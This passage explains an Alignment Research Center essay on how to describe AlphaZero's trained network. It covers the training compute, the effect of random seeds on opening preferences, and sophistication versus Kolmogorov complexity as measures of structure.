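The difficulty is the computation needed to turn the short program into a trained network. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained for a million steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about four billion positions, counting repeats. That leaves out the searches behind every move of the training games. Someone who had only the short program would have to do all of this before getting a move from the trained network. The finished parameters are a much longer description, but they store the result of the training, so the network can judge a new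 position straight away.

The seed also affects what the network learns. McGrath and colleagues trained four networks from different seeds and compared their replies to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two gave the Berlin defence a probability of more than 88%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured another reply, which many players today consider equally good. Without the seed, the short program describes many strong networks that differ on such points.

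The Alignment Research Center's essay relates this to sophistication, a measure that counts only the part of a description that captures structure and leaves out details that might as well be random. A long string of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication. For AlphaZero, the training program would supply the structure, and the seed would pick out one of the many networks the program could produce.

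But this still ignores running time, and a program that takes months to reveal its structure does little to help someone understand the network. The essay suggests a series of descriptions, from the short program to longer ones that run progressively faster. Its author calls these thoughts half-baked, and nobody has written the intermediate programs for AlphaZero. Those programs might have to spell out ideas like the one behind the bishop move to g5. The short program also leads to that idea, but a chess player could read all of its code without finding any advice about bishops.
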